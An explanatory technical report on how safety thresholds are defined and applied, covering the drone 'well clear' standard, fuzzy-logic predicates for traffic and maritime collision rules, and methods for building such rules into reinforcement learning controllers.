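Weibel and colleagues used 5% because it was the lowest risk they could compute, as ten million encounters were too few to trace the 1% line in the horizontal plane. They said that choosing the right level would require further analysis of all the safeguards between a loss of separation and a collision. The method therefore replaces a judgement about distance with a judgement about risk, which people can at least compare with the risks they accept elsewhere.

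### The agreed definition

A government Science and Research Panel coordinated further studies by NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Weibel's group worked (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017, *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*). The panel recommended a definition of "well clear" to the FAA and to Special Committee 228 of RTCA, a body in which industry, government and universities write standards for aviation equipment. The final version followed comments from the FAA and the committee. RTCA published it in 2017, and the FAA issued matching technical standard orders that October.

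Under this definition, a drone is no longer well clear when three conditions hold at the same moment:

h ≤ 450 ft

HMD ≤ 4,000 ft

0 ≤ τ_mod ≤ 35 s

The vertical separation h is the current difference in altitude. HMD, the horizontal miss distance, is how far apart the aircraft will be horizontally at their closest point if both keep flying straight at constant speed. The condition on HMD stops the system from reporting two aircraft that are closing fast but will pass miles apart.

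The third quantity, modified tau, estimates the time left. Plain tau is the range divided by the closing speed, and it fails when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft flying side by side, 1,000 feet apart and closing at 5 feet per second, have a tau of 200 seconds, but if one of them turns, they could collide within a few seconds. TCAS engineers solved this by adding a distance called DMOD, which is 4,000 feet in the drone definition:

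τ_mod = (DMOD² − r²)/(r·ṙ)

Here r is the horizontal range and ṙ is its rate of change, which is negative while the aircraft converge. The formula reduces plain tau by the fraction DMOD²/r². This reduction is tiny at long range, but at 4,000 feet it brings τ_mod to zero. Inside that distance the definition sets τ_mod to zero, so the time condition holds however slowly the aircraft are closing. Outside it, τ_mod is infinite if the aircraft are not converging.

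Suppose a drone and an aeroplane approach head-on at 200 knots each. They close at 675 feet per second, and at a range of three nautical miles, or 18,228 feet, the formula gives

(4,000² − 18,228²)/(18,228 × −675) ≈ 25.7 s

The modified tau of 25.7 seconds is below the 35-second threshold, so the time condition is met. Plain tau would be 27 seconds. If the aircraft are also 300 feet apart in altitude and on course to miss each other by 1,000 feet, the drone is no longer well clear, even though the aeroplane is still three miles away.

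At this closing speed, the boundary is about 24,300 feet ahead. For an aircraft catching up at 50 feet per second, it is about 5,000 feet behind. At the closing speeds implied by Ott's averages for pilots in a simulator, the formula puts the boundary 10.2 km ahead and 1.9 km behind. The pilots put it at about the same distance ahead, but more than twice as far behind.

The formula also registers a loss of well clear in some situations where no pilot would. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, found this in cases where two aircraft had already passed each other and were moving apart when one climbed or descended behind the other. The drone's operator might then start an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre.

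The opposite error can occur vertically, where the definition has no time threshold. An aeroplane 1,000 feet above a drone and descending towards it at 2,000 feet per minute counts as well clear for another 16 seconds, by which time it is less than 14 seconds from the drone's altitude. Under one of the panel's candidate definitions, the aeroplane would have stopped being well clear earlier, at 667 feet above the drone, because that definition also excluded aircraft within 20 seconds of reaching the same altitude.

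### Why 700 feet became 450

The panel had tuned two candidates so that 1.5% of losses of well clear would lead to a near collision if nobody took avoiding action. One had the same 35 seconds and 4,000 feet as the final definition but a vertical threshold of 700 feet. Johnson and colleagues compared it with a 450-foot version. They simulated a day of about 18,000 possible drone flights against radar tracks of crewed aircraft from each of 24 days in 2012.

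| Vertical threshold | Losses of well clear | Near collisions | Near collisions per loss | Losses preceded by a TCAS order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 ft | 16,867 | 270 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 450 ft | 11,938 | 270 | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The 700-foot version is better on both safety measures in the table, but American air traffic controllers treat 500 feet as sufficient vertical separation between an aircraft flying by instruments and one flying by sight. If a drone cruises on instruments at 5,000 feet and a private aeroplane crosses above it at 5,500, both are where they should be. Under a 700-foot threshold, this would count as a violation, and the drone might leave its assigned altitude to correct it. The threshold therefore had to be below 500 feet to fit the existing convention, although the risk target alone would have led to a higher number.

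The risk per loss rose from 1.6% to 2.2% because the smaller volume left out 4,929 losses that did not lead to a near collision. The number of near collisions stayed at 270, since a near collision happens within 100 feet vertically and so crosses both boundaries. Both percentages depend on how much harmless traffic the boundary takes in. A designer could lower the risk per loss by widening the boundary on the sides where near collisions seldom start, or raise it by tightening the boundary there, even if no flight became safer or more dangerous.

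The last column matters more because, at most altitudes, TCAS can order a crew to climb or descend when another aircraft is within 600 feet vertically. A drone 500 feet above or below can therefore be well clear by its own definition while the other crew is already taking emergency action. The NASA slides *Overview of ACES Simulation for Evaluating SARP Well-Clear Definitions* call that combination "undesirable", and the 2009 workshop would not have considered it well clear.

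Engineers dealt with this conflict separately. Earlier simulations had shown that near collisions became more likely if a drone changed its vertical speed by more than 500 feet per minute close to an aircraft that was following TCAS. RTCA therefore added a zone in which the system gives the drone no new altitude to fly to and only small changes in vertical speed. In a draft, the zone applied when the aircraft were close in time and met two vertical conditions, being within 800 feet vertically *and* soon to be at the same altitude. Thipphavong and colleagues pointed out that TCAS joins its two vertical conditions with "or", so it could issue an order before the drone entered the zone. They tested versions with "or" on 1.3 million encounters, and the committee adopted one of them.

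The 700-foot figure was kept as a warning level. An algorithm that RTCA used to validate its standard warns the drone's pilot not to climb or descend when another aircraft is 450 to 700 feet above or below. Johnson and colleagues had found that a vertical buffer was necessary. With alerts at a modified tau of 90 seconds but no vertical buffer, half of the alerts came 17 seconds or less before the loss of well clear, because aircraft often turned or changed altitude at short notice. Raising the alert's vertical limit to 700 feet increased the median warning time to more than 25 seconds, but it also raised the share of alerts that would not have led to a loss of well clear from 44% to 59%.

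### A smaller number for aircraft without transponders

Johnson and colleagues concluded that, to meet the 2017 definition, a drone would need to detect aircraft at least four to five nautical miles ahead and three behind, plus more range for alerting and manoeuvring. It can detect aircraft with transponders by their radio signals, but it needs radar to find others. Serres (2019) reports in *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* that the radar in the standard weighs more than 50 pounds (23 kg), too much for many medium-sized drones.

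Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, therefore looked for a smaller boundary that would apply only to aircraft without transponders. TCAS cannot detect such aircraft, and they don't carry it, so a large boundary was no longer needed to avoid setting it off. The group simulated a million encounters for medium-sized drones flying at 40 to 100 knots. The table compares their four candidates with the 2017 definition, all with a vertical threshold of 450 feet. The fourth column, from Serres, gives the number of near collisions with detect-and-avoid as a share of the number without it.

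| Miss distance | Modified tau | Near collisions per loss, no avoidance | Near collisions remaining with avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 7% | 2.8% |
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% | 2.1% |
| 2,200 ft | none | 5% | 2.1% |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.5–4% | 1.6% |
| 4,000 ft (2017) | 35 s | 2.2% (from the earlier work) | 2.8% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, so the largest boundary did no better than the smallest at preventing near collisions. This is probably because the system alerts the remote pilot up to 60 seconds before the drone reaches the boundary, so the boundary's exact position has little influence on the outcome. The committee chose 2,200 feet with no time condition, which was the simplest candidate and had better alerting characteristics.

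Serres gives 5% as the risk limit that the 2017 definition had to meet, and Chen and colleagues call the same figure desirable. Neither explains why 5% is acceptable. Weibel and colleagues had used the same level in 2011 because limited computing time kept them from going lower. The later groups may have had a better reason for choosing 5%, but if they didn't, how close a drone may come to a glider depends partly on that computing limit.

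### Should a weak sensor change what "clear" means?

Chen and colleagues had two reasons for a smaller boundary. The other aircraft has no TCAS, and the drone cannot carry a big radar. The absence of TCAS removes from the encounter one of the harms that the larger boundary was meant to prevent. But the small radar is only a limit of the drone's equipment, and it does not reduce the danger to the people in the other aircraft, just as poor eyesight does not entitle a driver to a shorter safe distance.

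The case for taking sensors into account is stronger than that comparison suggests. The original standard already depended on a sensor, the human eye. Weibel and colleagues considered it unreasonable to expect pilots to avoid an aircraft they can't see, and suggested that later work might base the boundary on the range at which pilots spot each other. A boundary also gives no protection if the drone can't detect other aircraft in time to stay outside it. Suppose a drone at 100 knots meets an aeroplane at 170 knots head-on, and the drone's radar reaches two nautical miles, or 12,150 feet. The 2017 boundary is then about 16,900 feet from the aeroplane, so the drone has lost well clear before its radar detects the aeroplane. With the 2,200-foot boundary, the drone has 22 seconds after detection to turn before it reaches the boundary.

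Serres found the same problem in simulation. When the radar range fell to two nautical miles, near collisions increased sharply under the 2017 definition but hardly changed under the 2,200-foot one. The larger boundary made a drone with short-range radar less safe. The simulations left out sensor noise, which would make all the results worse.

But 2,200 feet is a strange meaning for "well clear", because in the head-on example the two aircraft are less than five seconds apart at that distance. An aeroplane pilot who saw a drone there would probably not feel well clear of it, and near-collision statistics do not measure pilots' alarm. Johnson and colleagues say one purpose of the separation is to avoid "excessive concern" among nearby pilots, and Weibel and colleagues say a complete definition would also cover turbulence from the other aircraft's wake. The smaller number is easier to defend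 as a target for the drone's steering logic than as an interpretation of the legal phrase.

A regulator could also restrict the drone instead of relaxing the definition. A slower drone has more time to react to aircraft that its short-range radar detects, and Chen and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a limited range may be acceptable at low closing speeds. If a drone still cannot keep the distance that the other pilot needs, the regulator can keep it out of airspace where it would meet aircraft without transponders. Otherwise, the people in those aircraft bear the added risk. Currently, a drone must keep further from an airliner than from an old two-seater without a transponder, although the people in both have the same interest in avoiding a collision.

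### Small drones and airports

For small drones, the Science and Research Panel arrived at a well-clear distance of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. *Safe separation defined*, a report from the American association of aircraft owners and pilots (AOPA), describes how crop-spraying pilots supplied GPS logs of real flights because radar coverage is poor near the ground. The researchers used these logs to simulate millions of encounters. Using a vertical distance of 250 feet instead of 450 makes a large difference at low altitude. For a drone at 200 feet, it lowers the altitude at which an aircraft can pass overhead and stay well clear from 650 feet to 450 feet.

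One of the researchers compared the resulting risk to that of nuclear power plants, but said the conclusions still needed validation. The comparison is hard to assess without knowing which risk he meant, since the risks per encounter, per flight hour and per year can differ by many orders of magnitude. The near-collision measure also suits small drones poorly, because a 400-foot miss is a much larger multiple of a one-metre drone's size than of a business jet's.

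Validating the well-clear thresholds took years. A research project for the FAA, ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, started from the observation that the thresholds often rested on simulations in which no aircraft takes avoiding action. Nobody had yet assessed them as a whole against the right-of-way rules, sensor limits, or what other pilots would accept. The drone-traffic company Unifly (2026), one of the participants, announced in January that it had finished its part.

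Airports need their own thresholds. Neither the 2017 standard nor the small-drone simulations covered flight near them. Aircraft waiting to land fly close together on purpose. If the usual circuit runs half a nautical mile from the runway, an aircraft on it passes about 3,000 feet from one that is landing, inside the 4,000-foot limit. At similar heights, a drone using the 2017 definition would raise frequent alerts about normal traffic, and its pilot would soon learn to ignore them. The 1,500-foot candidate was once a proposal for airports, although Chen and colleagues call its 7% risk "risky". A busy airport can tolerate a smaller distance partly because aircraft there follow predictable paths, which a risk model built from open airspace does not reflect.

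### The FAA's rules for flights beyond visual line of sight

These thresholds matter most when the remote pilot cannot see the drone. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that Part 107, the current US rules for small drones, generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, and that flights beyond that need individual waivers. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that larger projects have used other waivers, including one for flights from the Louisiana coast to an oil platform.

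In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general framework for such flights. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under government review since 10 July and had a statutory deadline of 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, operators depend on waivers and exemptions.

The FAA's proposed rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), would change which aircraft must stay well clear of others. A Part 108 drone would normally have the right of way over crewed aircraft. But it would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, to those taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and to all aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. It would need to detect aircraft that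 are not broadcasting only in that airspace and over those areas.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed the right-of-way proposal, and many raised practical problems with making crewed aircraft yield to drones. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026 to ask about cheaper broadcasting devices. Some commenters wanted to require such devices in all low-flying aircraft, while others thought drone operators should bear more of the cost by fitting detect-and-avoid equipment.

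The proposal solves the problem of a drone's weak radar by removing most of the need for radar. The pilot of the aircraft that isn't broadcasting must instead keep well clear of the drone, which may be a metre or two across. At 100 knots, an aeroplane covers 2,000 feet in 12 seconds, and its pilot has no instrument that shows where the drone is.

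## Using degrees instead of cutoffs: fuzzy predicates

Under the 2017 definition, a drone 451 feet above an aeroplane is well clear of it, but one 449 feet above may not be, even though no pilot could see the difference. Every threshold creates a jump like this, however carefully engineers derive it. A fuzzy predicate avoids the jump by returning a degree between 0 and 1 instead of true or false, so a gap can be safe to degree 0.7.

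### Fuzzy sets

In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) proposed a way to describe classes that have no precise test of membership, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. He gave each object a grade of membership from 0 to 1, and called the rule that assigns the grades a membership function. For "much greater than 1", he suggested a grade of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a function "precise, albeit subjective", since the grades are exact but someone else might choose different ones.

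"Safe headway" can work the same way. Headway is the time a car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. Suppose a headway of 1.8 seconds or more, which matches Germany's half-speedometer rule, is safe to degree 1, and a headway of 0.9 seconds or less is safe to degree 0. Between the two, the degree rises in a straight line:

degree = (headway − 0.9)/0.9

A headway of 1.35 seconds then has degree 0.5. At 100 km/h the degree rises from 0 at 25 metres to 1 at 50 metres, so each centimetre changes it by 0.0004. This offers an answer to the heap paradox. It is very nearly true that a gap one centimetre shorter than a safe one is also safe, but the small errors add up, and 2,500 such steps lead from fully safe to not safe at all.

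Most rules combine several conditions. Zadeh took the smaller of the two degrees for "and" and the larger for "or", and he subtracted the degree from 1 for "not". If the headway is safe to degree 0.5 and the road is dry to degree 0.8, "safe headway and dry road" has degree 0.5. Zadeh also defined a product of fuzzy sets, which would give 0.4. Both methods agree with ordinary logic when every degree is 0 or 1, so a designer can't use ordinary logic to choose between them. The minimum depends only on the worst condition, whereas any condition with a degree below 1 lowers the product.

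Using the minimum for "and" also makes a headway of 1.35 seconds "safe and not safe" to degree 0.5, whereas ordinary logic treats any such contradiction as false.

### From a degree to an action

A car's brakes need a command in m/s², so the controller has to convert the degree into one. The simplest method is a cutoff. If the controller brakes whenever the degree is below 0.6, it brakes whenever the headway is below 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 seconds, or 40 metres at 100 km/h. This is the same sharp threshold as in the rule "headway ≥ 1.44 s".

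Zadeh also suggested using two cutoffs for the degree of membership. An object belongs to the set if its degree is above the upper cutoff, does not belong if it is below the lower one, and is indeterminate in between. This allows for doubtful cases, but it replaces one sharp boundary with two.

Fuzzy controllers usually use the degree to set the strength of the action instead. Suppose one rule is not to brake if the headway is safe, and another is to brake at 3 m/s² if it is not. The controller can average the two commands, weighting each by the degree to which its condition holds, a step engineers call defuzzification. At a headway of 1.35 seconds, this gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 m/s². The car brakes at 1.20 m/s² at 1.44 seconds and at 1.23 m/s² at 1.43 seconds, so a difference of a hundredth of a second changes the braking slightly rather than switching it on or off.

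### The fuzzy safety model

One of the two reference drivers in UN Regulation No. 157 uses degrees instead of cutoffs. Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, presented it as the fuzzy safety model in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Testers use the model to decide whether a careful driver could have prevented a collision, for example after another car cut in.

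The model first checks whether the other car is moving sideways fast enough to enter its path before it has driven past. If so, it calculates two degrees of danger, where 0 means no danger. The first, the proactive measure or PFS, allows for the other car braking as hard as it can. It uses the braking formula for a safe following distance twice:

d_safe = v·τ + v²/(2·b_comf) − v_other²/(2·b_other) + 2 m

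d_unsafe = v·τ + v²/(2·b_max) − v_other²/(2·b_other)

Here τ is the reaction time, b_comf is comfortable braking, b_max is the hardest braking the model may use, and b_other is the hardest braking of the other car. A driver with a gap of d_safe can stop comfortably, while one with a gap of d_unsafe has to brake as hard as possible. The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the actual gap, then sets PFS to 0 if the result is above d_safe, to 1 if it is below d_unsafe, and to a linearly interpolated value in between.

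The second, the critical measure or CFS, assumes that the other car keeps its speed, so it rises above 0 only when a collision is close. The two measures set the braking as follows:

braking = PFS × b_comf, if CFS is 0

braking = b_comf + CFS × (b_max − b_comf), if CFS is above 0

The United Nations regulation sets τ at 0.75 seconds, b_comf at 4 m/s², b_max at 6 and b_other at 7. The table applies these values to a car travelling steadily at 100 km/h when another cuts in at 80 km/h.

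| Gap | PFS | CFS | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 0 | 0 | none |
| 69 m | 0.5 | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 7.4 m | 1 | 0.5 | 5 m/s² |
| 6 m | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

The model still has a cutoff at 86 metres, where it begins to brake. But the braking starts at almost zero and, over the next 34 metres, increases by only about 0.1 m/s² for each metre closer.

Mattas and colleagues compared the model with three others, using drone recordings of motorways near Cologne. They picked out 99 hazardous cut-ins. The human drivers avoided a crash in all of them, so a good model should classify every one as preventable. They also took 243,897 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes, where neither car changed lanes, and counted how often each model braked for the neighbour.

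| Model | Cut-ins wrongly judged unpreventable | Pairs in which the model braked |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula for the machine | 14 | 0 |
| Regulation's first reference driver | 9 | 3 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the first two models classified as unpreventable, the human drivers had never braked harder than 3 m/s², because they anticipated the cut-in and slowed early. Those two models react only in an emergency. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety reacts earlier, but it brakes either hard or not at all, so all 786 of its reactions called for hard braking. The fuzzy model braked in 6.5% of the pairs, mostly gently, and it braked hard less often than the human drivers did.

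Those drivers slowed at some point in 190,063 of the pairs, but the recordings do not show how often the neighbouring car was the reason, so the figure can't be used to justify the model's 15,782 false alarms. The model's developers also ran the comparison themselves, without tuning any of the models to the data.

An independent test confirmed both the strength and the weakness. In the 38 American near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues replayed, the fuzzy model never crashed. It braked before the human driver in 28 of them, including five where it braked more than two seconds earlier. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

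The sideways check probably explains much of this. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the car at 100 km/h, starting 69 metres behind one doing 80 km/h in the next lane, needs 14 seconds to get past. With 1.6 metres between them sideways, the slower car could close that gap in the same time by drifting at just 11 centimetres per second, so the model treats an ordinary wobble as a possible cut-in. Olleja and colleagues point out that this could distort the benchmark. If the model has already slowed for a harmless wobble when the other car suddenly swerves, it may avoid a crash that no careful human could have avoided, and a manufacturer would then have to match that result.

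The final result is still binary, because the regulation classifies a situation as unpreventable if the simulated car collides and as preventable if it doesn't. Mattas and colleagues also used the degrees to grade how difficult a preventable cut-in is, so that testers don't choose only easy ones. This grading uses cutoffs too. In their example, a cut-in is difficult if CFS rises above 0.9 and easy if PFS stays below 0.85. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) found in physical tests that the model could sort cut-ins by difficulty. The grading assumes a driver who only brakes. When Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) also let one of the regulation's reference drivers change lanes, that driver became a more demanding benchmark, especially for rear-end situations with a large difference in speed.

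### A fuzzy reading of the COLREGs

Pietrzykowski and Malujda (2012), in *Applicability of fuzzy logic to the COLREG rules interpretation*, proposed a similar treatment of the regulations for preventing collisions at sea. They argue that logic with only "true" and "false" leaves out the intermediate states that officers have to assess. They would sort the provisions into crisp and imprecise ones, then describe the imprecise ones with fuzzy sets based on navigators' experience and court decisions. The sets would mark the acceptable limits of interpretation, so a program could reject readings outside those limits and treat readings within them as more or less defensible.

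Under this plan, the 112.5-degree limit between crossing and overtaking is crisp, while "nearly reciprocal courses" in Rule 14 is imprecise. The survey in which seafarers were unsure about a ship 8 degrees off the bow suggests one possible membership function, with a membership value of 1 for a ship dead ahead and 0.5 for a ship at 8 degrees. Pietrzykowski and Malujda announce the sorting but do not carry it out rule by rule, and they give no membership function for any term in the COLREGs.

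Their worked example comes from Polish road law, which requires "particular caution" in some situations. They define "particular caution", "caution" and "no caution" as fuzzy sets of speeds. A speed of 45 km/h counts as particular caution to degree 1 and as caution to degree 0.5, and 90 km/h counts as no caution to degree 1. The example shows how easily a membership function can go wrong, because the degree of particular caution is 0 at 40 km/h, so a driver who slows down from 45 to 40 km/h counts as less cautious. Polish law also defines particular caution by the driver's attention and behaviour, which speed alone does not measure.

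The paper supports the proposal with the collision of the *Conti Harmony* and the *Gotland Carolina* off the coast of Iran in April 2008, in daylight and very good visibility. The *Conti Harmony* was the faster ship and approached from 97 degrees off the other's bow, slightly behind its beam, which made the encounter a crossing. An earlier analysis quoted in the paper suggests that the officer on the *Gotland Carolina* took it for overtaking. Neither ship took avoiding action.

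This is an awkward case for fuzzy logic because the officer probably misjudged one of the few provisions that already have a number. A gradual boundary between crossing and overtaking would have made his reading partly right. Degrees of membership would be more useful for another problem Pietrzykowski and Malujda mention, that the two officers may classify the same encounter differently. A controller that correctly classifies an encounter at 97 degrees as a crossing could also estimate how likely the other officer is to classify it differently, and prepare to act earlier.

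They also suggest using fuzzy logic for the stages of an encounter. A ship with the right of way must first keep its course and speed, then may act if the other ship does not, and finally must act. The COLREGs give no distances at which these stages begin. A degree that rises as the ships get closer could let the controller prepare for the next stage before it begins.

### Robustness as another graded measure

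The robustness measure from temporal logic also measures the degree of compliance. With a threshold of 1.44 seconds, a headway of 1.35 seconds has a robustness of −0.09 seconds.

The arithmetic resembles Zadeh's. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the standard definitions, which use the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". "Always" takes the minimum over the whole period, so a drive that dips once to 1.35 seconds scores the same as one that stays there for an hour.

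Robustness measures how far the car is from a threshold, while a membership function replaces the threshold with a slope. Robustness therefore still has a sharp line at zero between meeting the rule and breaking it, whereas a degree of 0.5 implies no verdict. A degree also stops rising once the gap is fully safe. Robustness keeps growing with the gap, so a controller that maximises robustness would drop further and further back unless something else kept it close.

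Robustness also depends on the units. Suppose a rule requires a gap of at least 40 metres and a speed of at most 100 km/h, and a car has a gap of 45 metres at 90 km/h. The margins are 5 metres and 10 km/h, so the minimum is 5 and the gap requirement appears tighter. If speed is measured in metres per second, its margin is 2.8 and the speed limit appears tighter. A designer has to scale the two margins to make them comparable, which takes much the same judgement as drawing two membership functions.

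The danger of a given shortfall also depends on how the cars are moving. If two cars are each 5 metres too close to the car ahead, their gaps have the same robustness, even if one is dropping back and the other is closing in. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, therefore calculate robustness from predictions of how the vehicles could move next. Their motion planner, which used this measure, obeyed traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers in their recorded data.

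### Degree, probability and disagreement

A degree of 0.5 is different from a probability of 50%, and Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical". If a sensor measures the headway imprecisely, there may be a 50% probability that the headway is above 1.44 seconds, and a better sensor would remove that uncertainty. But even when the headway is known to be exactly 1.35 seconds, it is safe only to degree 0.5.

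Probabilities and degrees of truth also call for different actions. If there is a 50% chance of ice on a bridge, the car will find either ice or a dry road, and it should slow down enough for ice. If the bridge is known to be "icy to degree 0.5" because it has a few thin patches, the car can choose a speed for that surface. Two independent events with a probability of 50% each occur together 25% of the time, but two conditions that each hold to degree 0.5 hold together to degree 0.5 when degrees are combined by taking the minimum.

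A controller may need both a probability that a neighbouring car is about to change lanes, which will soon prove true or false, and a degree to which the gap it leaves is "safe". *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses the other car's sideways movement as evidence of a lane change, and compares the resulting probabilistic model with the fuzzy one in the same simulator.

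Disagreement among speakers is also different from partial membership. Suppose ten driving instructors each have a firm minimum headway, and their minimums are evenly spread between 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. The share of instructors who accept a given headway then rises in roughly the same straight line as the membership function, even though each instructor considers any given headway either safe or unsafe. At 1.35 seconds, half of them accept the headway, which gives 0.5. Ten instructors who all found 1.35 seconds borderline could produce the same value, so a designer who builds a membership function from a survey should keep the individual answers.

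### Objections to membership functions

A membership function is arguably as arbitrary as a threshold. It may even be worse, because the designer has to choose two end points and a shape instead of one number. In the fuzzy safety model, for example, Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking at 3 m/s², whereas the regulation uses 4. For the car at 100 km/h behind one at 80, the model starts to react at 118 metres with the first value and at 86 metres with the second.

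The usual reply is that errors matter less when braking increases gradually. At 100 metres, the paper's version brakes at 0.8 m/s² and the regulation's does not brake at all, a real but mild difference. If both controllers were all-or-nothing, with the same two starting points, one would brake fully and the other not at all. Smoother control is a practical advantage, but it doesn't make either end point correct.

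Another objection is that where the slope should start and end is also vague. If nobody can say exactly where a headway stops being safe, nobody can say why 1.8 seconds is fully safe and 1.79 only to degree 0.99. There is no good answer to this if fuzzy logic is meant as a theory of what "safe" means, since it assigns exact degrees to a word that has none. The problem is much smaller for a controller, because under the two braking rules above, a car with a headway of 1.79 seconds would brake at 0.03 m/s², which nobody on board would feel.

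The hardest objection is that courts must decide whether a driver broke the rule, and a judge cannot convict somebody to degree 0.6. Pietrzykowski and Malujda note that penal provisions must be read literally and not stretched, and a partial match with the wording is a poor basis for punishment. Somebody therefore still has to set a cutoff for legal purposes, although degrees can matter once a court has found a violation. Germany's fines for tailgating, for example, rise as the gap shrinks.

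The degrees are worth recording even when the law sets a cutoff. If a log records only "complied", an engineer can't distinguish a car that kept a headway of 1.8 seconds all day from one that kept 1.45. Jiao argues in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* that there is no hard boundary between conflicts and safe interactions in traffic, and that interactions without a collision provide more information about risk than collisions do. An engineer who sees a fleet's degrees falling can correct the controller before anybody crashes.

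The record can also preserve disagreement that a single number would hide. If the membership function comes from the ten instructors, a controller that acts only below degree 0.6 accepts a headway of 1.44 seconds, which four of the ten consider too short. The manufacturer may have good reasons for siding with the other six, but a court or regulator can see that it did so and ask why.

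## Building the thresholds into a reinforcement learning controller

A threshold or membership function can grade a manoeuvre, but the grade has no effect on a controller that learns by trial and error unless the designer connects it to the learning. The designer can reduce the reward when the controller breaks the rule, limit how much it breaks the rule on average, or remove rule-breaking actions from its options. How much protection the same threshold gives depends heavily on which method the designer uses.

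### Penalties, constraints and masks

The easiest way to build in a threshold is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the controller crosses it. *Sim2Sea* (2026) reports that most work combining ship control with navigation relies on rewards shaped by the COLREGs or by the geometry of collision courses. But a controller trained this way learns to break the rule in situations where doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, gave a simulated ship 50 points for reaching its destination and took away 50 for a collision and 25 for running out of time. Counting only these amounts, a ship that is about to run out of time gains on average from any gamble with more than a 25% chance of reaching its destination, even if every failure is a collision. A collision penalty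 of 500 would raise that figure to 86%, which would make such gambles rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a well-designed reward does not guarantee a safe policy, because trained controllers perform poorly in situations unlike those in their training. The advantage of penalising violations is that the designer needs no model of the ship or the traffic, because the controller learns from experience what leads to them.

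A constraint keeps the rule separate from the reward. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each violation, and a limit d. The program then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the standard limit applies to the mean. With d = 0.1, a policy passes if it breaks the rule once in every ten voyages, and also if it breaks the rule ten times in one voyage out of a hundred. Programs usually discount later costs as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps into the voyage counts as only 0.37 of a violation at the start.

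Setting d to zero would forbid all violations only in theory, because the program has to estimate the average cost from samples. A common method raises the penalty for violations while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. *CSPO* (2026) points out that this method can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that each ideal update of its algorithm satisfies the constraint, but the version that trains a neural network satisfies it only approximately.

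Action masking requires the most preparation. A program checks each available action and lets the controller choose only from those that pass. It must check beyond the next step, because a car could speed up and still be at a legal distance one step later, yet be going too fast for braking to keep it legal after that. The program therefore passes an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one action that would also pass. A controller that starts in such a state always has a permitted action. The check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject some safe ones.

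This guarantee holds from the first step of training, whereas the other two methods let the controller break the rule while it learns. The guarantee depends on a model that covers everything the real vehicle and its surroundings can do. Krasowski and colleagues also describe two methods similar to masking that let the controller choose freely and then correct unsafe choices. Simple replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, and the other method swaps it for the nearest safe one. In their tests on balancing a pendulum and a small drone, masking and both of these methods kept the system safe, and simple replacement performed best on average.

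### From the COLREGs to parameters

Krasowski and Althoff built a mask for a 175-metre container ship crossing open sea while one other ship approaches. The table matches their main parameters to the requirements they represent.

| Requirement in the COLREGs | Parameter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A turn large enough for others to notice | smallest change of course | 20° |
| "Nearly reciprocal courses" (head-on) | largest deviation in bearing and in heading | 5° |
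| Risk of collision | how far ahead the program checks | 420 s |
| Passing at a safe distance | gap, in lengths of the other ship | 2 |
| Acting in ample time | reaction time | 60 s |
| Acting in ample time | manoeuvre time | 70 s |
| Holding course when the other ship must give way | largest change of course | 10° |
| Safe speed | maximum velocity | 9.5 m/s |

The reaction time is the time an officer would need to decide whether the encounter will last, not how fast the officer could respond.

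The paper cites no trials with observers to support the 20 degrees, which is half the turn that one reference site gives as a clear example. The 5 degrees is a narrow reading of "nearly reciprocal". The seafarers Park and colleagues surveyed were already in doubt at 8 degrees, and Rule 14 requires a ship in doubt to assume a head-on meeting and turn to starboard. If the other ship is 8 degrees to port, the controller instead treats the encounter as a crossing in which the other ship must give way, and holds its course.

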